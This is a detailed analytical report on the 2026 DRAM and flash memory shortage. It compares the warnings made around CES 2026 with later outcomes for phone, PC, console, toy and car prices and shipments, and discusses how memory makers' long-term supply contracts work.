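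VTech did not mention memory, and it also blamed conflict in the Middle East for higher energy and freight prices. It makes telephones and manufactures products for other companies as well as making toys, so its margin is only a rough guide to the toy business. A start-up with more memory in each toy and no supply contract could have been in trouble months earlier. Nex, which makes a motion-controlled console for children, blamed memory when it announced a $50 price increase in March, according to Kotaku's *RAM Crisis Is Forcing Super-Popular Kids Console To Raise Prices Again*.

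AFP also gave smart rings as an example. Counterpoint Research's *CES 2026 wearables market overview* (2026) describes a RingConn ring that tracks blood pressure and vibrates to give health alerts. It also covers the Pebble Index 01, a $75 ring with a microphone and a button for recording voice notes. An hour of compressed speech takes up only about 10 megabytes, and the wearer's phone can transcribe it. A ring like this needs so little memory that higher prices should hardly affect it.

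No maker of wearables appears to have discussed memory publicly at CES either. The clearest warning about wearables in January came from a chip distributor quoted in The Standard's *Surging memory chip prices dim outlook for consumer electronics makers* (2026), who predicted "significantly higher prices" for laptops, phones, wearables and gaming devices "very soon". A copy of the story on LexisNexis (2026) identifies the speaker as Tobey Gonnerman, president of Fusion Worldwide.

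Gonnerman also said that some products had risen in price by 1,000% in two quarters, to eleven times their earlier price. The benchmark DDR4 chip had risen to a little over four times its September price, so he was presumably describing extreme cases. A distributor sees many of these because companies turn to it for chips they can't get elsewhere, and it can also make money from them.

### Handheld gaming PCs and consoles

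At the show, Lenovo announced a version of its Legion Go handheld gaming PC that runs SteamOS, the operating system of the games company Valve. It would start at $1,199, according to GameHaunt's *Lenovo Legion CES 2026* (2026), while a rival, the Asus ROG Xbox Ally X, started at $999. The games site Player One, relying on the site GamesRadar, attributed the high price to memory costs and other factors. That is plausible, but Lenovo does not seem to have given this explanation itself.

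Acer was not ready to discuss an American release of its Nitro Blaze handhelds and blamed changing tariffs and unstable market conditions, according to India TV's *CES 2026 signals to future of handheld gaming PCs* (2026). Memory could be one of those market conditions, but Acer did not say so.

Asus had been more direct in December, shortly before it announced its January price increases. Wccftech took the headline *“Everybody’s Going to Have to Increase Prices”, Says ASUS* from an interview with Sascha Krohn of Asus. The statement was a prediction about the industry, not a price for any particular handheld.

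Most of the comments about consoles came from journalists. AFP listed consoles among the devices that need DRAM. In GamesBeat, Dean Takahashi wrote that the shortage could delay new consoles and had already made existing ones less affordable. This was his own inference, and he included part of it in the question about gamers that Jensen Huang didn't answer. Neither AFP nor Takahashi quoted a console maker or mentioned Microsoft or Sony.

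Outlook Respawn's *Samsung Warns* (2026) went further. Its headline said Samsung had warned that console prices would "soar". Samsung doesn't make consoles, and Wonjin Lee had not named any product in the warning at CES.

Nintendo's president, Shuntaro Furukawa, discussed memory that week in an interview with a Japanese newspaper, the Kyoto Shimbun, published on 9 January, the same day as AFP's report. He said that Nintendo was watching memory prices and tariffs very closely, and he dismissed a question about raising prices as "hypothetical", according to VGC's *Nintendo is monitoring high RAM prices and tariff impacts very closely*. Nintendo faced pressure on its profit from each console rather than a shortage of consoles. Wang (2026), in *Memory price surge spares Nintendo's Switch 2 so far*, reports Furukawa as saying that supplies of the Switch 2 were stabilising worldwide, though Japan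 was behind other markets.

A Switch 2 contains 12 gigabytes of LPDDR5X from Micron and 256 gigabytes of flash from SK Hynix. TrendForce estimated that Nintendo was paying 41% more for the DRAM and 8% more for the flash, according to TweakTown's *Nintendo paying 41% more for RAM chips used in Switch 2*. The same DRAM for a Galaxy phone cost $33 in early 2025 and then rose by $37. If Nintendo also started from $33, a 41% increase would add about $14 per console. The two estimates may cover different periods, and Nintendo may also have agreed some of its prices before the steepest increases.

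Investors were already worried. Nintendo lost about $14 billion in market value during December, TweakTown reported. In February, Nintendo's president, Shuntaro Furukawa, said that memory had not significantly affected the current year's results but could if prices stayed high, according to Scientific American.

Valve announced the Steam Machine, a small gaming PC for the living room, before CES. In early February, about a month after the show, it said that memory and storage shortages meant it had to "revisit our exact shipping schedule and pricing", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Valve delays Steam Machine and says it is reconsidering pricing*. Valve was much blunter than Nintendo had been in January.

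### What carmakers said

The car industry talked about AI at CES. S&P Global's *CES 2026 spotlights automotive technology* (2026) describes carmakers shifting attention from electric vehicles to self-driving systems and talking assistants. Sony Honda Mobility presented its Afeela cars, which have several screens and video games, as "experience spaces on wheels". Nvidia introduced Alpamayo, an AI model with 10 billion parameters that helps cars handle difficult traffic, and Mercedes-Benz plans to use it. If a car ran the whole model at one byte per parameter, it would need 10 gigabytes of memory for the parameters alone.

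S&P Global's long list of announcements contains nothing about memory supplies, and no carmaker seems to have raised the subject publicly at the show. However, in S&P Global's *CES Recap* (2026), a webinar held the week after CES, the analyst Phil Amsrud reported "some concerns about memory supply chain in the short-term" among companies that make processors for cars. He did not name the companies.

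Chinese carmakers discussed the shortage much more openly in January, but they did so outside CES. Gasgoo's *Is the Auto Chip Shortage Coming Again?* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's chairman, Lei Jun, said in a livestream that memory was adding thousands of yuan to the cost of each new SU7. William Li, the founder of Nio, called memory the industry's heaviest cost burden of the year and advised people to buy a car soon, which would also benefit Nio. An executive at Li Auto warned that carmakers might receive less than half the memory chips they ordered in 2026.

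Ford's finance chief, Sherry House, answered a question about memory supplies at an investor conference in February, according to The Drive's *The next car chip shortage is here* (2026).

### Why cars depend on older memory

A modern car uses DRAM mainly in two places. The dashboard computers need it for maps, screens and voice assistants. The driver-assistance system needs it to process a constant stream of data from cameras and other sensors, so that the car can brake or stay in its lane. A basic car needs little DRAM for either, while an expensive one with several screens and hands-free driving needs much more.

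Many of these systems use DDR4 or LPDDR4, which the memory makers were phasing out in favour of newer types. A carmaker can't simply switch to LPDDR5, because each processor supports only certain types of memory. The change may require a new processor and circuit board, as well as changes to the software.

The new parts then have to pass reliability tests. Carmakers expect a chip to last ten years or more in freezing winters and next to a hot engine, and standards such as AEC-Q100 specify tests for these conditions. These requirements raise costs and leave carmakers fewer suppliers, according to 3DTested's *Chip scarcity assaults auto industry amid the worsening Nexperia and DRAM crisis*. Carmakers also keep a design in production for years. S&P Global noted in May that some dashboard and driver-assistance systems designed several years earlier were due to stay in production until 2027 or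 2028.

### The December forecast for cars

In December 2025, Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S, analysts at the car-industry research firm S&P Global Mobility, forecast that carmakers would get the memory they needed in 2026 and 2027 if they paid as much as other customers. Prices in new contracts could be 70–100% higher in 2026 than in 2025. The memory makers had said they were retiring DDR4 and LPDDR4 only for consumer products, and the analysts expected production for cars to continue until the end of 2027.

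The analysts expected supplies of the older memory types to run out quickly from 2028, whatever carmakers were willing to pay. Yet the ten most common dashboard designs planned for that year, and eight of the ten most common driver-assistance designs, still used them. The analysts thought the two years left were enough for carmakers and their suppliers to switch to LPDDR5 if everyone started quickly.

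They give inconsistent figures for the value of the DRAM in a car. In one place they say it ranges from less than $10 in a basic model to more than $100 in a high-tech one. Elsewhere they put it at about $24 for the average car in the smallest class and more than $150 for some premium cars. Using the higher figures, a 70–100% price increase would add $17–24 to the cost of a small car and at least $105–150 to the cost of those premium cars. Even an extra $150 is only 0.25% of the price of a $60,000 car.

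This is why the analysts did not expect higher memory prices to reduce car production. A shortage is a bigger danger than high prices, because a carmaker can't finish a car that is missing a chip. In 2021, the industry built over 10 million fewer cars because of a shortage of other kinds of chips. Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S expected only occasional disruption this time, mostly from some companies panic-buying more memory than they needed.

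Their colleague Matthew Beecham sounded more alarmed. CarExpert's *The next thing that could hurt global vehicle production* quotes him predicting "panic buying and production disruptions across the industry", along with the same 70–100% price increase. A carmaker can absorb $24 a car much more easily than a stopped production line.

Prices rose faster than S&P Global had expected. By January 2026, LPDDR4 for cars already cost about 70% more than a year earlier, the bottom of the range forecast for 2026. Lei Jun's figure of 2,000 yuan, about $280, was nearly twice the largest increase for a car with $150 of DRAM. He may have been counting flash as well, and Chinese electric cars tend to contain more memory than most cars.

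CarExpert reported that the investment bank UBS thought Tesla and Rivian, which put a lot of effort into self-driving systems, were more at risk than Ford and General Motors. They are more exposed to higher memory costs because their cars need more memory. But S&P Global found that companies that had moved early to LPDDR5 memory were less exposed to a cut in supply, even if they used a lot of it. A cheaper car whose dashboard uses older LPDDR4 memory could be harder to keep in production.

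Carmakers also have less freedom than toy makers to drop features. Nio removed two functions from the rear entertainment system of its ES8 late in 2025 because of a chip shortage, according to Gasgoo. But many driver-assistance features are compulsory in Europe or help a car earn a good safety rating, and large screens often attract buyers to expensive models. S&P Global therefore expected carmakers that ran short of memory to build fewer cheap cars and keep making expensive ones, which use more memory but also earn more money.

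## What happened to the products after the show

Samsung unveiled the Galaxy S26 on 25 February 2026, seven weeks after Wonjin Lee said at CES that the company might have to consider "repricing our products". Most versions cost more than the S25 models they replaced, but the increases varied widely by model and country.

### Galaxy S26 prices

The table gives American launch prices from Android Authority's *I did the math* (2026), which rounds them to the nearest $10.

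| Model and storage | Galaxy S25 | Galaxy S26 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 256 GB | $860 | $900 | $40 (5%) |
| Plus, 256 GB | $1,000 | $1,100 | $100 (10%) |
| Plus, 512 GB | $1,120 | $1,300 | $180 (16%) |
| Ultra, 256 GB | $1,300 | $1,300 | none |
| Ultra, 512 GB | $1,420 | $1,500 | $80 (6%) |
| Ultra, 1 TB | $1,660 | $1,800 | $140 (8%) |

The cheapest S25 had cost $800, so the starting price went up by $100. But that phone had 128 gigabytes of storage, and Samsung no longer offered a version with so little. Between versions with the same storage, the price went up by $40.

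Memory costs alone cannot explain these differences. The cheapest standard S26 and the cheapest Ultra both have 12 gigabytes of DRAM and 256 gigabytes of flash, so memory costs should have risen about equally for both. Yet Samsung raised the standard model's price by $40 and left the Ultra's unchanged. It must have also considered other factors, such as how much profit each model made or what its buyers would accept.

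Memory costs show up more clearly in Samsung's prices for extra storage. Going from 256 to 512 gigabytes cost $120 on the S25 Plus and S25 Ultra, and $200 on the S26 versions. On the spot market, the four flash chips needed for another 256 gigabytes rose from about $12 in September to $60 in mid-January. Samsung's $80 increase more than covered that $48 rise, but flash prices were still climbing and the phones would be on sale for many months.

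In South Korea, the standard S26 cost 1,254,000 won, according to Digital Today. That was 99,000 won, or 8.6%, more than the S25, which cost 1,155,000 won according to Wccftech's *The Inevitable Comes To Pass*. It was the smallest increase in the Korean range, where prices rose by 99,000 to 295,900 won per model, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Call a taxi for me"...Galaxy S26 makes AI easier to use*. FN News had predicted increases of 44,000 to 88,000 won for the 256-gigabyte versions, less than even the smallest actual increase. It had also said that prices abroad might not change.

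One report just before the launch instead overestimated the price increase. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Lifts Galaxy S26 Ultra 1TB 20% on Memory Costs* (2026) relayed a claim in The Chosun Daily that the 1TB Ultra would cost about 400,000 won more than its predecessor, well above the largest increase The Asia Business Daily reported at the launch.

Australian buyers paid A$1,549 for the standard S26, up from A$1,399, and A$1,849 for the Plus, up from A$1,699, according to Information Age. The Ultra started at A$2,199, only A$50 more than before. The cheapest Ultra cost slightly less than its predecessor in a few markets, according to Gizchina's *Samsung Galaxy S26 Series Full Price breakdown* (2026).

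### How much of the increase was memory?

Samsung told The Verge that memory shortages had made a "significant contribution" to the new Galaxy S26 prices, and that other components and American tariffs had also had some effect, according to Information Age. TechRadar's *Samsung hikes price of Galaxy S26 lineup over S25* nevertheless complained that Samsung would not blame the memory shortage. In Tom's Guide's *Samsung on Galaxy S26 and Galaxy S26 Plus $100 price hike*, Drew Blackard, who manages mobile products at Samsung's American subsidiary, put more weight on the upgrades Samsung had added over several years while keeping its prices steady.

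Tariffs were probably a minor cause of the price increases. The United States charges tariffs on imported phones, yet the price of Samsung's standard S26 rose by 4.7% there, compared with 8.6% in South Korea and about 11% in Australia. If tariffs had been the main cause, the US increase would probably have been the largest. However, Samsung could have spread the cost of tariffs across all its markets, and exchange rates also affect local prices.

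Processor costs may have contributed to the price increases. The Asia Business Daily attributed the increases in Korea to higher component costs, including the processor. Samsung had replaced Qualcomm's processors with its own Exynos chips in some S26 models, a change that analysts quoted by The Financial Express thought could help its profit margins on phones.

The February prices soon looked low against the cost of memory. Using the upper figure of a 98% rise in the first quarter, the 12 gigabytes of DRAM that cost Samsung's phone division about $70 in late November would have cost about $139 by the end of March. Average DRAM prices rose another 47% in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026), which would take the cost to about $204. If the division's price followed these averages, its memory bill for each phone rose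 by $134 in about seven months, more than any of the American price increases on the 256-gigabyte models. This helps explain how Samsung's phone business sold more expensive phones and still lost money in the third quarter.

### Fewer phones, sold for more

In December 2025, IDC's worse scenario for 2026 was a 5.2% fall in phone shipments. It later forecast much larger falls.

| Date of IDC's forecast | Phone shipments in 2026 | Average phone price in 2026 |
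|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2026 | −12.9% | $523 |
| 26 May 2026 | −13.9% | $550 |
| 26 August 2026 | −16.7% | $581 |
| 2 December 2026 | −14% | about $585 |

*Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026* (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026) gives the February figures. The May shipment forecast is from IDC (2026), and IT Brief Australia gives the accompanying price. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) gives the August figures, which many news stories were still repeating in the autumn. For December, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reports a forecast average price of $682 in 2027, up 16.5%, which implies an average of about $585 in 2026.

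A 14% fall would leave 1.09 billion phones, down from 1.27 billion in 2025. It would still be the steepest annual fall on record.

IDC became less pessimistic between August and December, even though smartphone shipments fell by 22% to 255.3 million in the third quarter, the largest drop in any quarter so far, according to its *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). In August, IDC had expected a 27.2% fall over the second half of the year. A fall of that size in the third quarter would have meant about 238 million phones, some 17 million fewer than the actual figure. The difference is about half of the 34 million phones that IDC added back to its annual forecast.

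Some of those phones may not have reached buyers. IDC noted in October that several phone makers had raised production despite slow sales, because they expected parts to be even scarcer in 2027. IDC counts phones when makers ship them, so a maker that builds up stock in shops raises the 2026 total but lowers its later sales.

Most of the fall in shipments came late in the year. If 2025 shipments were split evenly between the two halves, the August forecast implies a fall of only about 6% in the first half of 2026. In the spring, anyone checking Roh's warning about shipment volumes would have found a fairly weak market but no collapse.

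### Why the average price rose faster than most price tags

IDC expected the average phone to cost 28.7% more in 2026 than in 2025, while US price increases for the S26 ranged from zero to 16%. Both can be right because the average also rises when cheap phones disappear. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) explains that this can happen even if no phone changes its price.

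By a rough calculation, the drop in shipments of phones priced below $100 could account for $34 of the $130 increase in the average price. Makers shipped 173 million of these phones in 2025, and shipments fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026. Suppose shipments fell by 60% over the whole year, or about 104 million phones, and that the missing phones had sold for $80 on average (an invented figure). Removing them from the 2025 market, and changing nothing else, raises the average price from $455 to about $489. Shipments of phones between $100 and $200 were also falling, so the full effect must be larger.

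The Galaxy Ultra was still available at $1,300, but many of the cheapest phones were no longer on sale. Popal and colleagues explained that the companies making them already had very thin margins and were dropping models they could not sell at a profit. IDC's own December forecast still had about 180 million phones under $200 shipping in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025, so Francisco Jeronimo's claim in the article that "the era of the cheap smartphone has ended" goes too far.

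Apple was hardly affected. In December, IDC expected shipments of Android phones to fall by 21.4% in 2026, while its forecast for iPhones in 2027 implies about 254 million in 2026, roughly the same as in 2025. The Android figure may overstate the contrast a little, because IDC counts HarmonyOS, the Chinese company Huawei's operating system, separately. In August, IDC expected HarmonyOS to nearly triple to 51 million phones. If some of this growth came from Huawei replacing Android on its own phones, that part of Android's decline would not reduce total phone shipments.

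IDC had predicted in December 2025 that Apple and Samsung would cope best, and both gained market share in the third quarter.

Phone makers as a group still took in about $638 billion in 2026, around 10% more than in 2025, based on the December forecast. But memory makers and other suppliers took much of the increase. In October, IDC estimated that phone makers' memory costs had risen about 350% in a year, to four and a half times their earlier level.

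At CES, Wonjin Lee hoped that AI features would persuade people to replace their phones in 2026. Jeronimo reported in October that many buyers were keeping their old phones longer because of higher prices. Some may have liked the new features but decided they weren't worth the money.

By May, the war between the United States and Iran had also raised oil and transport prices, according to IT Brief Australia, and in October IDC said that important components other than memory were expensive too. IDC consistently called memory the main cause of the decline, but it did not estimate how much of the decline memory caused.

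### PCs sold well until the summer

PC shipments followed a similar pattern but worsened more abruptly mid-year. They did not decline in the first quarter. They then fell by 3.8% in the second quarter and by 20.1% in the third, to 62.7 million, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026).

The warnings helped delay the fall in shipments because PC makers, distributors and shops expected higher prices, bought early and filled their warehouses. By the third quarter they had plenty of machines and few buyers at the new prices. Normally the industry ships more PCs in the third quarter than in the second, but in 2026 it shipped 9.1% fewer.

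In December, IDC expected 255 million PCs for the full year, down 13.9%. TrendForce's worst case for notebooks a year earlier had been a fall of 10.1%, and IDC's for all PCs had been 8.9%. The annual figure also implies a very bad end to the year. Shipments in the second and third quarters together were about 18 million below their 2025 level, while IDC expected the whole year to be about 41 million below. As the first quarter did not decline, the fourth would have to be at least 23 million down. (This assumes that IDC counts PCs in the same way in its quarterly and annual figures.)

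IDC's March forecast implies that the average PC would cost about 14.5% more in 2026. Ubrani and Reith (2026) expected shipments to fall by 11.3%, and Tiger Brokers' *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026* adds that revenue would grow by 1.6%. The implied price increase is far above the 3–8% in IDC's December scenarios, though below the 20% that PCWorld reported during CES. As with phones, part of the increase would come from cheap models disappearing.

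Memory was again the main cause of the poor third quarter, but IDC also blamed logistical disruption and a weakening economy. The early buying had also moved some sales to earlier in the year.

### Did devices come with less memory?

IDC expected phones to come with less memory and storage for the same price. Its text on Tiger Brokers gives the example of a phone that had 12 gigabytes of DRAM and 256 gigabytes of flash in 2025. A year later, the same money might buy 8 gigabytes of DRAM and 128 of flash. IDC also expected basic PCs to have noticeably less memory and storage.

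Samsung did the opposite with the standard S26, which kept 12 gigabytes of DRAM and came with at least 256 gigabytes of storage. But flagship phones are a poor test of the prediction, because IDC expected cheap devices to be affected most. The clearest change in cheap devices by August was that makers were dropping models.

Gangwar reports that in early December 2026 some shops were also still selling laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory for less than $500, though IDC warned that this might be the last holiday season with such offers. These prices are surprising at first because, by the calculation used above for the Galaxy, a PC maker buying that much laptop memory in the summer would have paid about $270, more than half the price of the laptop.

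The early buying probably explains these deals. A shop with too many laptops built from cheaper memory can discount them, and has good reason to if customers are staying away. IDC had said in October that full warehouses could lead to promotions. The deals therefore reflect memory prices at the start of the year, and a laptop built in December would be much harder to sell for $500.

### Memory prices did not settle by July

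AMD's David McAfee had expected memory prices to stabilise within three to six months of CES, between April and July, but they were still rising very quickly in that period. Besides the 47% increase for DRAM, TechSpot reports that flash prices rose by 63% in the second quarter. If TrendForce's final forecast for the first quarter was right, conventional DRAM that cost $100 at the end of 2025 cost about $280 by the end of June.

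He was less wrong about the direction of memory costs. IDC reported that phone makers' memory costs rose by a low double-digit percentage in the third quarter, after rising roughly 50–100% in each of the quarters before. Although the increases were slowing, a company that had followed his forecast and postponed a product until summer would have paid nearly three times as much for its DRAM.

Framework had promised in January to lower its computer prices once the market calmed down. In December, memory prices were still going up.

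Flash prices rose faster than DRAM prices in the second quarter. This worked against Phison's plan to replace some of a laptop's DRAM with flash, but did not undermine it, because flash had been much cheaper to begin with.

### Games, toys and cars

Valve's delay of the Steam Machine in February and Nex's price increase in March are the clearest effects on games and toys, because both companies named memory as a reason. VTech's warning in May is weaker evidence because it didn't mention memory as a reason. For cars, by January the price of older memory had already reached the bottom of S&P Global Mobility's forecast range for 2026.

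### The warnings and the outcomes

The table covers forecasts made between December 2025 and the end of January 2026. Full-year figures for 2026 are IDC's December forecasts.

| Who warned | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wonjin Lee, Samsung | Samsung might have to consider new prices | Most Galaxy S26 models cost more than the S25, by up to $180 in the United States |
| FN News | S26 prices up 44,000–88,000 won in South Korea, perhaps unchanged abroad | Up 99,000–295,900 won in South Korea, and up in the United States and Australia |
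| Wonjin Lee, Samsung | AI would persuade people to replace their phones | Phone shipments down 14%, with many buyers keeping old phones longer |
| Counterpoint Research | Average phone price up 6.9% | Up 28.7% by IDC's count |
| IDC, worse scenario | Phone shipments down 5.2%, PC shipments down 8.9% | Down 14% and 13.9% |
| TrendForce | Notebook shipments down 5.4%, or 10.1% at worst | Shipments of all PCs down 13.9% |
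| David McAfee, AMD | Memory prices stable within three to six months | DRAM up 47% in the second quarter and still rising in December |
| Dean Takahashi, GamesBeat | Possible delays to new consoles | Valve delayed the Steam Machine in February |
| S&P Global Mobility | Car memory 70–100% dearer in 2026 contracts | LPDDR4 for cars already up about 70% by January |

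## How the expected end of the shortage moved during 2026

People at CES disagreed about how long the shortage would last. AMD's David McAfee expected memory prices to settle within three to six months. IDC thought the effects could last well into 2027, and some people Wired met at the show expected the shortage to last for years. By November, even the more optimistic forecasts put relief in the second half of 2028.

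Relief means different things in these forecasts. McAfee meant that prices would stop rising, while memory makers usually mean that supply will catch up with demand. Laptop buyers are waiting for prices to fall, which could take much longer.

### From months to years

When CES opened, Micron had already told investors that supplies would stay tight beyond the end of 2026. SK Hynix had predicted in October 2025 that HBM would be scarce through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025).

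In the summer, both companies forecast a longer shortage. On 24 June, Micron said that DRAM and flash would stay tight beyond 2027. It expected supply to improve gradually in 2028 but could not say when supply would catch up with demand. In July, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, said 2027 would be the industry's worst year for supply and that demand would exceed his company's capacity until after 2030, as 杨 reported in *SK海力士CEO：2027年将迎来史上最严重存储芯片短缺*. SK Hynix had just raised $26.5 billion by selling shares in the United States. Its new shareholders would gain from a long shortage, and both companies were trying to sign customers to long contracts.

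Lenovo also expected a lasting change. At the ISC supercomputing conference in June, one of its executives said of the memory market that "it will never be like it was last year" (Killian (2026), in *Lenovo says the 'RAMageddon' is the new normal, outlines survival guide*). That rules out a return to 2025 conditions but does not indicate when the shortage will end. Lenovo has a commercial interest in customers accepting its higher prices rather than waiting for them to fall.

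Wallace Kou, who runs the SSD controller designer Silicon Motion, gave one of several more forecasts in late July. He expected the shortage to worsen in 2027 and to ease no earlier than the second half of 2028 (Han, 2026, *Memory shortage to worsen in 2027 as AI inference strains supply*). Silicon Motion's customers need flash to go with its controllers, so a shortage can reduce its sales, but fear of a shortage can also make customers order early.

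Adata and Apacer buy memory chips and assemble them into modules. Adata's chairman thought the shortage could last another decade (Udinmwen, 2026, *Adata boss predicts memory shortages and soaring DRAM prices will persist*). Apacer's chief executive gave no end date but warned that module makers might receive over 70% fewer DRAM chips in 2027 than in 2026 (Uko, 2026, *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%*). Both companies gain when prices rise after they have bought chips, and Apacer had stockpiled $383 million of memory. Adata's forecast is the hardest to believe, because a chip factory begun in 2026 should be running long before 2036.

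On 30 July, Jaejune Kim of Samsung's memory business told analysts that the shortage would worsen in 2027 and continue in 2028, according to The News International's *Samsung sees chip shortage lasting until 2028* (2026). AFP's *AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch* (2026) attributed the forecast to Samsung's finance chief. Samsung had a reason to reassure investors, who had been worried that AI spending would slow. But the shortage was also hurting its phone division, which had just made its first loss.

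In September, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, warned that the shortage could be worse in 2027 than in 2026 (Fan, 2026, *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*). Expensive memory discourages people from buying PCs with Intel processors, so he had less reason than a memory maker to exaggerate the shortage, although it is also a convenient explanation for weak sales. Two weeks later, Micron's Sanjay Mehrotra said supplies would be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*).

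SK Hynix repeated in October that the shortage could last through 2030, according to Ganglani (2026) in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. TechRadar's *Chinese chipmaker could hugely ramp up RAM production in 2028* reports that Dell's chief executive has named the same year. Dell has to explain its own price increases, and customers who expect years of scarcity are less likely to put off buying.

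Team Group, another Taiwanese module maker, was slightly more hopeful. On 2 November its chief executive said the worst would last until the end of June 2027, and that supply and demand would balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest (Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Team Group had just reported record quarterly revenue and a gross margin of 49.3%.

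Whether the shortage ends in 2028 or lasts through 2030 depends mostly on AI demand. Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, expects new fabs to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028. According to Herbst, he has warned that memory booms have always ended when new supply arrived. For the shortage to last through 2030, demand would have to keep outgrowing supply for two or three years after those fabs open.

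By McAfee's standard, relief could come sooner. TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM contract prices would rise by 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Swain, down from the 90–95% it forecast for the first. But Microsoft's Xbox business, which raised console prices on 1 August, expected memory and storage prices to double again by autumn 2027. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) quotes its announcement. Doubling in five quarters requires rises of about 15% a quarter, so prices would nearly double even if they kept rising at the slower rate forecast for late 2026.

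### Why new factories take so long

A memory maker needs permits and a power supply before it can build a fab. It then fits out a dust-free cleanroom, installs the machines and makes trial wafers. Customers test the chips before placing large orders. Even then, output rises slowly, and Mehrotra said a new fab starts to make a real difference only "a few quarters after initial output".

On its June call, Micron blamed delays on long construction times, a shortage of skilled building workers, complicated permits and the need for more electricity. Another reason it gave was that memory makers have traditionally increased output by shrinking circuits to fit more bits on each wafer, but each new generation now brings a smaller gain. They therefore need more wafers and more cleanroom space. Some have converted flash space to DRAM, which makes flash scarcer.

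Micron said during CES that its first new Idaho fab should open in mid-2027 but produce little useful output before 2028. A second Idaho fab will add capacity only after 2028, according to Micron.

SK Hynix plans to start using the cleanroom at its new Indiana plant in the second half of 2028 and to begin volume production in the third quarter of 2029, according to The Korea Times' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). The plant will package HBM by stacking DRAM chips made elsewhere, so it will not add to the supply of wafers. Team Group's new plant in New Taipei City, due to open in the second quarter of 2027, is also unlikely to ease the shortage, because Team Group depends on chips from other companies.

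### How long-term contracts work

While they wait for new fabs, memory makers are selling more of their output years in advance. A typical agreement with Micron runs from 2026 to the end of 2030, though carmakers generally sign for three years. Under these "take-or-pay" contracts, customers must pay for an agreed amount of memory even if they no longer want it.

Micron's largest agreements also limit the price. For existing products, the maximum is generally the market price in the second quarter of 2026, and there is also a minimum. For example, a customer might agree to buy a million chips a quarter at between $20 and $40 each (invented prices). If a shortage raises the market price to $60, the customer pays $40 million for chips worth $60 million. If a glut lowers it to $10, the customer still pays $20 million for chips worth $10 million.

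By the end of September, Micron had signed 26 of these agreements, some lasting into 2031, according to 鲍 in *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%*. Customers had committed $32 billion to secure them, mostly as cash deposits. These payments are better evidence that large buyers fear a long shortage than any executive's forecast. But a buyer can sign a contract to 2030 without expecting the shortage to last that long, since an AI company whose $3 million racks are useless without memory might pay heavily to avoid even a small risk of running short.

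The minimum prices also seem to be far below the market price. In June, Micron said that 14 of its first 16 agreements guaranteed it about $100 billion over the remaining term, or roughly $22 billion a year. That is about 13% of its sales at the time, although the 16 agreements covered a fifth of its DRAM and a third of its flash. Micron said the minimum prices would give it higher margins than at the peak of any earlier boom, but its gross margin would still be about 69% if its prices that quarter were halved and its costs stayed the same.

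Other memory makers have signed similar contracts. SK Hynix's run for five years, according to Money Today (2026), and Samsung's are binding for several years (Chen, 2026, in *Samsung*). The table combines figures from Micron, Chen, Ganglani, and Burke and colleagues. The percentages are only roughly comparable because the companies measure their commitments differently.

| Company | Memory under long-term contracts |
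|---|---|
| Samsung | 60–70% of capacity planned |
| SK Hynix | More than 50% of capacity for 2027 and 2028 |
| Micron | 20% of DRAM and a third of flash by June 2026, with about half of revenue or more expected later |
| SanDisk (flash) | 50% of output in 2027 and 67% in 2028 |
| Kioxia (flash) | 50% of volume in 2028 planned |

Micron also said in September that customers had committed to more than 75% of its 2027 output. That figure presumably includes shorter contracts.

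These contracts can leave small buyers with less memory when a fab has production problems. Suppose a fab makes 100 units and has promised 65 to contract customers, leaving 35 for everyone else. If a problem cuts output by 10%, to 90, the contract customers still get 65 and everyone else gets 25, a fall of 29%. If output rises by 10%, to 110, and the contracts stay the same, everyone else gets 45, or 29% more.

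In an ordinary year, small buyers may lose little from the contracts, because large customers would have bought much of this memory anyway. But memory makers can no longer easily move supply between customers, which is a bigger change. JP Morgan, quoted by Burke and colleagues, said the contracts "dramatically decrease the flexibility" of memory makers to supply consumer goods.

Team Group's chief executive said his company could not get enough memory under its contracts and had to buy the rest on the spot market for 30–50% more. Those contracts probably lacked the firm volumes and deposits that large customers had agreed to.

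### Did memory makers abandon consumers?

Steve Burke and his colleagues at Gamers Nexus, a PC hardware site, argue that memory makers now put their ten largest customers ahead of everyone else. They also accuse the makers of using long contracts to suppress the usual price cycle, so that memory never becomes cheap again.

In remarks the article quotes, Samsung told investors that swings in demand for consumer products had caused repeated booms and slumps, and that longer contracts should make its business more stable.

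Micron's accounts support the complaint that prices have risen far more than costs. Its revenue in the quarter to late May 2026 was about 4.5 times that of a year earlier, while its production costs rose only 10% (Micron, 2026). The gross margin of its phone and PC unit rose from 24% to 87%.

Those margins also weaken the claim that Micron abandoned consumers for better customers. Its phone and PC unit had a higher gross margin than its cloud unit, whose margin was 83%, so Micron had good reason to keep supplying phone and PC makers. The claim fits SanDisk better. Its consumer revenue fell by 5% over a year, while its data-centre revenue rose about 14-fold. Since flash prices had risen steeply, SanDisk must have sold consumers much less flash.

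Nine of Micron's first 16 long-term agreements were with smaller customers in the car industry, so Burke and colleagues are wrong about Micron when they write that memory makers reserve their long contracts for "only their largest 5-16 customers". Carmakers that worried about supplies in January could therefore get some protection, though a start-up that makes toys would struggle to pay a deposit or promise to buy memory for five years.

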